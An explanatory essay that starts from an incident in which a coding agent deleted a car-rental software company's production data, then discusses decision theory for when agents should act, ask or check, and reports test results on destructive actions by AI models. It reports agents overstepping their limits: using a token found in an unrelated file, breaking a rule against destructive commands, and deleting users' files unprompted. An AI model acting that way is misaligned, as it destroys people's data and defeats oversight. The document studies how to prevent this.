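The nine-second deletion in OECD's records happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes events up to the day after in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk where the hosting company Railway stores a customer's data.

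To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume as the production database, so the agent's single command deleted both. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume or read how Railway's volumes worked, and that it had broken a written rule against destructive commands. Language models can invent reasons for what they did, so the reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But neither Crane nor Railway mentions any check before the deletion.

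On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The deleted data could be recovered. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), restoring the data took about an hour, from storage the agent couldn't reach. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes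 it as apparently complete. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody was already handling the request.

A full copy of the data existed, and the outage made the mistake obvious. Most of the harm came about because only Railway's staff could restore the data. While Crane waited for them, rental businesses that had never heard of the agent bore the consequences.

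Whether a deletion on Railway could be undone depended on how and when somebody made it. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the equivalent command deleted the volume at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had used that command on the wrong volume and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and quoted a warning from the documentation. After PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the command. An agent could not have told from the command alone whether the deletion was reversible.

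PocketOS's recovery does not justify the agent's decision. The documentation described the deletion as permanent, and the agent had no reason to expect that the host held another copy. It could also easily have waited, since Crane could have fixed a mismatched credential when he next checked.

Other customers can't assume that Railway will be able to help them, either. Some weeks later, docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a database command had wiped a business's bookings and financial records. This time the volume was intact and only its contents were gone. The accepted answer on Railway's forum was that the company's safeguards cover the loss of a volume, not commands that a customer runs inside a working database. The customer replied that Railway's account of the PocketOS rescue had arguably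 implied that its safeguards covered more than they did.

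## Asking, checking and choosing a recoverable action

Besides deleting PocketOS's volume or leaving it alone, the agent could have looked up which environments used it, copied the data first, or asked Crane. As with two options, the rule is to work out the expected loss of each and choose the option with the lowest. The extra options often take little time or effort, and one of them can be better than both acting and holding back.

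### The trash folder

The assistant is 97% sure that nobody needs the spreadsheet. Losing it for good would waste 200 minutes, and leaving it as clutter would waste 1. Suppose the assistant can also clear the file away by moving it to a trash folder, and restoring it from there takes 3 minutes.

| Choice | Cost if nobody needs the file (97%) | Cost if somebody needs it (3%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
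| Delete it | 0 | 200 | 6.00 |
| Leave it | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Trash it, if people notice every loss in time | 0 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Trash it, if people notice half the losses in time | 0 | 101.5 | 3.05 |

If someone always notices that a needed file is gone before the trash empties, trashing is by far the best choice. If people notice only half the losses in time, trashing has about three times the expected harm of leaving the file alone. If q is the share of losses that people notice in time, the expected harm of trashing is 0.03 × [3q + 200(1 − q)]. This is below 0.97, the expected harm of leaving the file alone, only if q is above about 85%.

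Designers can raise q by keeping trashed files longer or by telling people what the agent has moved. If a notice raised q from 50% to 90%, the expected loss would fall from 3.05 minutes to 0.68. One notice can cover a whole batch of files.

Permanent deletion can still be right if using the trash creates work later. Suppose each trashed file adds 0.1 minutes of work because somebody eventually has to deal with a full disk, and people notice every loss in time to restore the file. The assistant should then leave a file alone if it is less than 77.5% sure that nobody needs it, trash it between 77.5% and 99.95%, and delete it only above 99.95%, a level of confidence that few agents could justify.

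An agent can save a new version of a document instead of overwriting it, which keeps the old one recoverable, much like moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it. A draft is a weaker substitute for a sent message, because the recipient gets no reply until the user reads the draft and presses "send". By leaving a draft, the agent is in effect asking the user for approval.

### Chow's reject option

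Engineers worked out when a machine should pass a decision to a person long before language models existed. C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, studied machines that read printed characters. His paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gives the machine a *reject option*: it can decline to identify a character and leave it for a rescan or a human inspector. The machine should decline when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds

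(W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

where W_r is the cost of declining, W_e the cost of an error and W_c the cost of a right answer. If right answers cost nothing and an error costs four times as much as declining, this gives the 75% threshold from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. With only two possible answers, declining is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error, because the better guess is wrong at most half the time.

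Declining also loses answers that would have been right. Chow showed that as errors become rarer, avoiding each further error means losing more right answers. If a machine declines to identify a character whenever its chance of error is above 25%, it would have misread about one in four of the least doubtful characters it declines. With a 1% threshold, that falls to about one in a hundred. An agent with a strict threshold will likewise ask mostly about actions that are fine.

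*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's threshold is optimal only for a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. Searching for the two cut-offs that give the lowest total loss has worked better on real data. The SpamBayes developers used this kind of search for their "unsure" class.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied similar reasoning to an assistant that could interrupt its user. The assistant, a Microsoft Research prototype called LookOut, read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Its classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or fill one in for the user to edit and save.

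Horvitz compared the expected value of staying silent, asking and acting at every probability that the user wants the action. Asking is usually worse than doing what the user wants, but better than doing something they don't want. This gives two thresholds, one between staying silent and asking and another between asking and acting.

Suppose an agent has written an email confirming a price to a client. A wrong price would take 200 minutes to sort out, and failing to send a correct one would cost 20 minutes of chasing. Asking takes 2 minutes of the user's time, and the user always knows the answer. If p is the probability that the price is right, the expected costs are:

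- 200(1 − p) for sending the email
- 20p for holding it back
- 2 for asking

The agent should hold the email back if p is below 10%, ask if p is between 10% and 99%, and send it if p is above 99%. If the agent can't ask, it should send the email when p is above 91%. If the user is busy and a question takes 10 minutes of their time, the agent should ask only if p is between 50% and 95%. If a question takes more than about 18 minutes, asking is never the best choice.

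The thresholds in LookOut could therefore change with the situation. Unwanted help is more annoying when a user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be more certain before acting. When a user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold falls. Users could enter how much they valued each outcome or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people needed more time to read them. If the user didn't answer its question, it withdrew. When it couldn't identify a meeting time, it opened the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing, following a principle of "doing less" but doing it correctly. At worst, a wrong guess distracted the user, who still had to save the appointment. An agent that can delete files needs the same rule, but with much higher values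 for the harm a mistake can do.

People may struggle to say how many minutes a question is worth. Franc, Prusa and Voracek analyse two alternatives that don't require this number in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023). A designer can set the highest average loss they will accept on the cases the system decides, or the smallest share of cases it must decide. Either way, the best strategy is to rank cases by expected loss and decline to decide those above a cut-off.

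A user could tell an agent to ask about at most five actions in a hundred. The agent should use those questions where its best choice without asking has the highest expected loss, which may not be where it is least sure. Suppose it is 60% sure that nobody needs a build cache. Rebuilding the cache would take 5 minutes, and keeping it unnecessarily would waste 1 minute. The agent's best choice without asking is to keep the cache, with an expected loss of 0.6 minutes. If it is 95% sure of the price in the client's email, its best choice without asking is to send the email, with an expected loss of 10 minutes. It should ask about the email first.

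Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, extend the analysis to agents that use tools. Their framework has four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a suggestion or a draft. Silence includes the chance to watch for longer and step in later, so it carries option value. In terms of costs, a question's value as a source of information is

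the expected cost of the best choice now − the expected cost of the best choice after the answer − the cost of asking

For the email at 95%, the formula gives 10 − 0 − 2 = 8 minutes. If no answer would change what the agent does, the question has no information value and wastes the user's time. For the spreadsheet, if people notice every loss, moving it to the trash loses an average of only 0.09 minutes, so asking isn't worthwhile if the question takes longer than about five seconds.

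The framework also sets two limits that apply however much time an action is expected to save. The agent may not take an action that the user hasn't authorised, though it may ask for permission. It also may not take an action whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a fixed limit. Suppose an agent is 99.5% sure that nobody needs the manuscript that would take 300 hours to rewrite, and deleting it would save a full day's work. The expected loss is only an hour and a half, so weighing expected loss against time saved favours deletion. But a 0.1% limit on the chance of losing more than 100 hours would forbid it, because the chance here is 0.5%.

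### When a check can change the decision

An agent can often look something up instead of asking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. If the agent is posting routine printed documents, checking the address may be more trouble than an occasional mistake. If it is shipping something valuable to the same address, it should check first. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check from reliability alone.

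Their result applies to an action that depends on one assumption, such as the address being current, and uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the assumption is false. (Elsewhere p has been the chance that acting is right.)
- r is the chance that the check gives the right answer, whether the assumption is true or false.
- c is the cost of the check.
- κ (kappa) is the cost of abstaining, which the agent pays whether or not the assumption is true.
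- θ (theta) is the cost of acting when the assumption is false.

After a check, the chance that the assumption is false becomes p⁺ if the check confirms it and p⁻ if the check contradicts it:

p⁺ = p(1 − r) / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

p⁻ = pr / [(1 − p)(1 − r) + pr]

The check can pay for itself only if θ is between κ/p⁻ and κ/p⁺.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the target is wrong, the check is right 90% of the time, and abstaining leads to a loss of 1. A confirming check lowers the chance of a wrong target to 0.58%, and a contradicting one raises it to 32%. If acting on a wrong target would lead to a loss of less than about 3 (1/0.32), the agent should act even after a contradicting check, because the expected loss is still below 1. If the loss would be more than about 172 (1/0.0058), the agent should abstain even after a confirming check.

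| Cost of a wrongful action (θ) | Best choice without a check | Expected cost without a check | Expected cost with a free check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Act | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | Act | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 20 | Either | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Abstain | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 200 | Abstain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The check is most valuable when the agent would otherwise be indifferent between acting and abstaining. If checking carries a penalty of 0.3, it is worthwhile only when θ is between about 10 and 112, and if the penalty is above 0.76, it is never worthwhile.

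An imperfect check becomes useless when the stakes are high enough, because even a good result leaves the assistant too unsure to act. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that it can delete the 200-minute spreadsheet. A good result from such a check would raise its confidence to 99.4%, just short of the 99.5% it needs. It should leave the file where it is, move it to the trash, or find a better check. A perfect check is worth making however high the stakes are, provided it takes less than (1 − p)κ, which is 0.95 here.

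Several checks can also help when a single check would not. If two independent checks both confirm the target, the chance that it is wrong falls to 0.065%, and the agent can act as long as the loss from a mistake is less than about 1,540. At θ = 200, an agent that considers one check at a time would conclude that checking is pointless, although two free checks would cut its expected loss from 1 to 0.33. The checks must be independent, because reading the same outdated memory twice adds no information.

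Wang and colleagues found the same problem when they built a system that decides what to check. In development tests, a version that looked only one check ahead carried out 17% of the safe actions. A version that could also consider pairs of checks carried out all of the safe actions, but it spent far more on checks. Neither version let a harmful action through.

They then tested the system in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing device settings, after secretly changing some of the facts the agent remembered. Acting without checks was harmful in 67% of cases. Checking everything possible and then going ahead was still harmful in 24%, because that method didn't weigh the remaining risk against the harm a mistake would do. The new system let no harmful actions through, carried out every safe one and spent 38% less on checks than the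 method that checked everything. The harm rate across whole tasks was still 7%, since the agent sometimes misunderstood what the user wanted.

The core of the system did less well in a second simulated environment, AppWorld. There, 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action that it had let through, compared with 19% without checks. The agent completed 28% of tasks, compared with 35.5% without checks and 11% when everything was checked. In both simulations the reliability of the checks is stated, but real agents seldom know it.

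### How well people check

Having a person approve an agent's actions is also a check, one that takes time and can miss mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic published evidence that this check can be very weak. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

The 97% doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention, because most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. Chow's analysis predicts that a cautious system will ask mostly about harmless cases. A test of whether people notice dangerous commands has to include such commands.

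Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic permission checker blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the checker had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

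The share of dangerous commands the testers caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate didn't change.

Given these numbers, a person's approval is poor evidence that an action is safe. Suppose 5% of the commands an agent asks about are dangerous, and a user approves every safe one but catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Then 4.3% of the approved commands are still dangerous. If abstaining carries a loss of 1, the agent could act without asking as long as the loss from a mistake is less than 20. The user's approval raises that limit only to about 23.

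Results from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, grading how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had requested it. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker.

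Both comparisons have weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and each saw only one dangerous command. The test also didn't compare how often people and the checker stopped safe commands. The real sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Even so, a gap of 800 commands to 6 is hard to explain by these weaknesses alone.

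Some reviewers would also be more careful than the testers were. Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that using the checker in place of a person who carefully examines every action is "arguably a regression". It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Independent evidence suggests that few people review actions so carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of an incident or worrying practice did this, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

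### What a good question looks like

Agents should ask rarely, because each needless question makes users more likely to approve the next one without checking it. Anthropic reports that by 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. But asking less often isn't enough, since testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

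A question also has to include the information the user needs to answer it. Of the 290 reports of damaged files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31 involved approval prompts that lacked this information. Such prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that script contains.

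*Shall We Approve?* (2026) measured how much reporting a command's effects helps an AI model decide whether to approve or block it. The study paired dangerous tasks with safe twins. When the model received a report of each command's observed effects, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 1.0% of the safe twins. One system that judged commands from their text blocked 8.8% in both groups, so it couldn't tell harmful commands from safe ones. The experiment tested models, but people also can't see harm that is missing from the approval prompt.

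Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is only a correlation, but a diff gives people something definite to check. The high rejection rate for plans may have a similar explanation, although people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

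In the survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In both cases, the developer's answer can still change what the agent does.

When asking about the spreadsheet, the assistant should name the file, explain that the quarterly report links to it and that no other copy exists, and offer to move it to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. If nobody replies, the assistant should leave the file alone or move it to the trash, because silence isn't evidence that the team no longer needs it.

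Asking about an assumption can be more useful than asking about a single file. If the assistant is about to treat everything from before 2024 as old, it should ask whether the user meant that before it deletes anything. If the answer takes a minute and settles fifty deletions, the user spends about a second per file.

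## Inferring costs the user never stated

An agent can't ask about every file, and few users could tell it that losing a spreadsheet would be 200 times as bad as keeping one they don't need. That ratio, λ, also differs between a build cache and a manuscript, so one number wouldn't be enough. The agent has to estimate λ from the files, the user's earlier decisions and what it knows about people in general. Its training may also have given it habits that take the place of an estimate.

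### What people have kept and built

People have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treats that arrangement as evidence of what people want. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go around it.

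Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences. For each set, θ, it calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room as the robot finds it:

Pr(present state | θ) = Σ Pr(history | θ)

The sum runs over every history that ends in the present state. The algorithm then looks for the θ that best explains the room, given which preferences were plausible beforehand. It assumes that Alice nearly always takes the better option when it is much better, and chooses almost at random when the options are close. The robot learns little about whether Alice likes carpets, because she would have left the room in the same state either way.

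This approach can recognise changes that people want, which side-effect penalties from reinforcement learning can't. In one test, a toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces used batteries. One of Alice's two batteries is gone and the train is running. When the robot's instructions mentioned only the door, relative reachability counted use of the last battery as damage, so the robot let the train stop. The robot that reasoned about Alice's past put the battery in. But it also mistakenly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because that preference would have left the room in almost the same state as liking a running train. Similarly, if colleagues delete drafts after merging them into a report, an assistant could wrongly infer that drafts are worthless to them.

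Effort is the most useful sign for files. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of coming across an elaborate house of cards. Anyone would take care not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before, because somebody must have built it and wouldn't have taken the trouble without caring about it. The assistant can look for comparable signs in the shared folder:

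| What the assistant finds | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody spent about 200 minutes editing the file by hand | Rebuilding it would take about 200 minutes | The source data may be gone, or another agent may have made the edits in seconds |
| A script in the folder generates the file | Replacing it takes as long as running the script | The script may need inputs that no longer exist |
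| The same file exists elsewhere | Losing this one does little harm | Somebody may be about to delete the other copy |
| The file has survived earlier clean-ups | Somebody chose to keep it | Nobody may have looked at it |

Somebody who spent 200 minutes on a spreadsheet presumably expected it to be worth the time, but the report they needed it for may have gone out two years ago. Low effort is an even poorer guide to a file's current value. Typing the recovery key for an encrypted disk into a text file takes a minute, and losing that file could mean losing everything on the disk.

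A file's survival is good evidence that someone needs it only if an unneeded file could easily have been deleted. Suppose colleagues have cleaned up the folder three times, each time deleting half of the remaining unneeded files and no others. An unneeded file then has a 1 in 8 chance of surviving all three clean-ups. The odds that nobody needs the spreadsheet fall from 97:3 to about 12:3, so the assistant's estimate drops from 97% to 80%. If nobody has ever tidied the folder, the estimate should stay at 97%.

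The robot in Shah's experiments had the same weakness. When it knew that Alice's route had never taken her near a vase, it learned nothing from the vase being intact, and it broke the vase on the way to its own goal. It did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes where she would have had to avoid the vase.

Shah and colleagues' method also needs a complete model of how the surroundings change and a hand-picked list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends it to simulated robots with continuous movements. For example, the system works backwards from a single pose of a running "cheetah" to the movements that led to it. It learned to perform fairly well from a small number of such snapshots, but the paper concludes that they can't fully replace a stated reward.

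Preferences inferred from the present state mostly favour leaving things as they are, which is a problem when the user has asked for a clean-up. The request is itself evidence that the user doesn't want some of what is still there. Shah and colleagues balanced the inferred preferences against the instructions by adding the two, but suggested that a robot might do better to tell the person about the conflict and ask.

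### Choices near the threshold

A user's past decisions can reveal λ more directly. Suppose a user has approved every deletion that was 95% likely to be right and refused every one that was 90% likely. If they weigh the costs consistently, their threshold t lies between 90% and 95%. Since λ = t/(1 − t), they must think a wrongful deletion is between 9 and 19 times as bad as a missed one.

*Inverse decision theory* infers people's costs from their decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that difficult decisions reveal far more than easy ones. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease came back negative, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how somebody weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different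 priorities will choose differently. Similarly, a user who approves a deletion that is 99.9% likely to be right reveals only that their λ is below 999.

Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions an observer needs. To estimate the threshold to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing it, this many are enough:

m = ln(2/δ) / (dε)

Here d measures how many of the decisions fall near the threshold, and it equals 1 if their probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. If every decision is obvious, d is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

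If the decisions are evenly spread, the assistant needs about 370 of them to find the threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. That would be precise enough for λ = 9, but not for λ = 200, where the threshold is 99.5%. One percentage point lower is the threshold for λ = 66, and one percentage point higher is more than 100%. The assistant would need around 1,500 decisions to narrow λ to between 100 and 400. Past choices are therefore least informative about the files that matter most, unless many of the decisions are close calls.

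The calculation must also use the user's probability, which may differ from the agent's. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that nobody needs a file, but the user sees only the name "old_budget" and is 99% sure. If the user approves the deletion, the agent may conclude λ is below 9, when the approval shows only that λ is below 99.

Laidlaw and Russell allow for people who ignore some of the evidence, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. Estimating the threshold is about as easy as before if the observer knows what the doctor ignores, but if the observer has to infer that too, the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the precision. Their analysis still assumes that people minimise expected loss given the information they use, and they acknowledge that real people may not. Somebody who exaggerates small risks will seem to have a higher λ than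 they do.

Careless approvals can mislead an agent about how much users would mind a mistake. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, and an agent that treated those approvals as considered decisions would conclude that the testers hardly minded losing data. Refusals are better evidence because they usually show that somebody read the request, although users also refuse actions for reasons unrelated to the harm they could cause.

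One threshold may not fit all of a user's decisions. If somebody approves deleting a cache at 85% confidence but refuses to delete a contract at 98%, no single λ explains both choices. Laidlaw and Russell suggest splitting decisions by a relevant attribute and estimating a separate threshold for each group. They use this to test for unfairness, such as a doctor applying different standards to patients with and without insurance. For an agent, the groups could be types of file, but there would then be fewer decisions for estimating each threshold.

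An agent could also learn from the costs of past mistakes, but it knows those costs only for some files, and those files are not typical. In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Zadrozny and Elkan estimate costs and probabilities together and correct for this problem, which economists call *sample selection bias*. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, Elkan (2001) offered that paper as a way to handle rare classes, which is relevant here because needed files are often rare among clutter.

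Suppose the assistant estimates the harm of a deletion from requests to restore files from the trash. Most requests concern documents that people use every week and miss within the hour, so a typical loss appears to cause ten minutes of inconvenience. Nobody has asked for last year's tax records yet, so the assistant has no data on how much harm losing them would do. Zadrozny and Elkan's correction builds on a method by the economist James Heckman that first models which cases have a known cost, then adjusts the cost estimates accordingly. Their correction did well compared with MetaCost, an established method, on a difficult dataset from a 1998 data-mining contest. But it still needs some data, and a team may have no examples of lost tax records.

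### What a language model already knows

A language model can reasonably guess how bad it would be to lose tax records without having observed anyone lose them, because it was trained on a great deal of writing about what people keep, what they regret losing and how long things take to replace. Even with a new user, when it has no past decisions to learn from, it can infer that a doctoral thesis is worth more than a build cache.

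An agent's knowledge of people in general is best used as a starting estimate. A folder called "temp" usually holds disposable files, but some people write their thesis there. The agent should revise its estimate once it finds a hand-edited document in the folder or sees the user refuse a deletion.

There is little direct evidence that models rank actions by reversibility or stakes the way people do. Waghmare and Sufi's tool ratings are related, but they started mostly from an AI system's proposals, so they are not an independent human ranking.

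Developers test whether models ask before taking risky actions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communications and 0.93 for other actions that needed confirmation. But OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to ask before each test, so the scores show that it can follow a policy about which actions are risky. Testing whether the model can infer costs would require leaving out that policy and comparing its choices with those of the people who would bear the loss.

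### Rewarding a model for sparing the user's edits

Training can also make an agent avoid certain mistakes without estimating the harm they would do. OpenAI tried this after noticing that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made during the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), ordinary requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can also lead an agent to run commands that delete data.

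During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the model's work, and rewarded the model if it finished without reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line coding tool for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on a new test of avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for the previous coding model. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the improvement but pointed out that the model still failed 12% of the time. OpenAI built the test to be challenging, so 12% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

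OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a very different result on a harder test, in which models worked through long sessions and then had to undo their own changes while keeping the user's.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Long sessions: preserved the user's work | Long sessions: reverted its changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
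| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at leaving a user's edits alone during a task, but worse at preserving them when it had to undo its own. The reward may have taught it to protect the user's edits in one situation without teaching it more generally that losing a user's work is a serious harm. The model may also have lost track of which changes were its own, which no value of λ could correct. OpenAI later also trained its models to undo their own changes while preserving the user's, and GPT-5.5 did this much better but was still far from reliable.

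OpenAI's scores for earlier models also depended partly on extra prompts telling them to be careful. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without those prompts, while making it more autonomous. Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88 in the same comparison. Both models scored 0.44 on a combined measure of completing a difficult task without overwriting the user's data. If the two scores count the same runs, Sol avoided overwriting the user's data but failed the task in 39% of them. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect avoidance score, so the combined score is a better indication of whether training has set a sensible threshold.

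OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Eight days after OpenAI published those results, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) cited a report by The Register that the company had confirmed GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files without authorisation. OpenAI described the rare deletions as good-faith mistakes.

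OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model, released that September, as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on behaviour in such environments but none on the earlier destructive-actions test, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with the previous scores.

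### Deciding while λ is uncertain

Even with all this evidence, an agent will often be unsure what a file is worth. Suppose there is a 90% chance that λ is 1, because the file is a throwaway export, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000, because it is the only record of a year's measurements. The expected cost of deleting it is (1 − p)λ, which is proportional to λ, so the agent can use the average:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9

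t = 100.9 / 101.9 = 0.990

The agent should be 99% sure that nobody needs the file before deleting it, although the file is probably worthless. At 97% certainty, the expected loss is 0.03 × 100.9 = 3.0 from deleting it and 0.97 from keeping it.

Using the most likely value of λ, which gives a threshold of 50%, would be a mistake. So would averaging the two thresholds, which are 50% for λ = 1 and 99.9% for λ = 1,000. Their weighted average is only 55%. The threshold can't rise above 100% however valuable the file is, so the average leaves out nearly all of the possible loss.

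An agent that is 97% sure nobody needs the file should delete it only if the chance that it is the valuable kind is below about 3%. If the agent knew which kind it was, it would delete the throwaway exports and keep the measurements, and its expected cost would fall from 0.97 to 0.12. With λ in minutes, checking the revision history is worthwhile if it takes less than about 50 seconds, which an agent can easily manage.

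Using the average λ gives the wrong answer if valuable files are also more likely to be needed. Suppose somebody needs 1% of the throwaway exports but 21% of the measurement files. Overall, 97% of the files are still unneeded. But 70% of the needed files hold measurements, so the average λ among files that would be wrong to delete is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 700.3

This average is the right one to use, because only needed files can be wrongly deleted. It raises the threshold from 99.0% to 99.86% and the expected cost of deleting at 97% confidence from 3 to 21. The expected cost is seven times higher because costs and probabilities depend on each other, as Zadrozny and Elkan point out.

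Averaging λ can also fail when the cost of holding back is uncertain. For example, a wrongful action might cost 100 and a missed action 1, or, with equal probability, the reverse. The average λ is then about 50, which gives a threshold of 98%. But if the agent inverts the ratio, dividing the cost of a missed action by the cost of a wrongful one, the average is still about 50 and the threshold becomes 2%. The agent should average each cost separately before dividing. Both averages are 50.5, so the correct threshold is 50%.

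Very large but unlikely losses cause a different problem. A one-in-a-thousand chance that λ is a million adds 1,000 to the average, and nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably. If each tenfold increase in λ is a tenth as likely, every step adds the same amount and the average has no limit. The agent would then never delete anything, because some disaster is conceivable for any file. Designers can cap λ at a realistic upper estimate of what replacing the file would cost or, as Tang and colleagues do, separately limit the chance of a severe loss.

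### When an agent argues itself into acting

Letting an agent estimate the loss from a mistake also lets it find reasons to go ahead. Suppose the assistant notices a file called "budget copy" while trying to finish its clean-up. It guesses that the file is 90% likely to be a duplicate of the 200-minute spreadsheet, which would make losing the spreadsheet harmless. This lowers the average loss from 200 minutes to 20 and the threshold from 99.5% to 95%, so the assistant, which is 97% confident, deletes the spreadsheet. If only half of such guesses are right, the average loss is 100 minutes and the assistant should have kept the spreadsheet.

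A single bad guess about what matters to the user could favour either acting or holding back, but an agent under pressure to finish may keep guessing until it finds a reason to act. It could decide that old files are worthless, that the user's earlier approvals show a relaxed attitude, or that leaving the folder untidy would be a serious failure. Each of these is sometimes true, so the mistake is hard to spot from the agent's reasoning.

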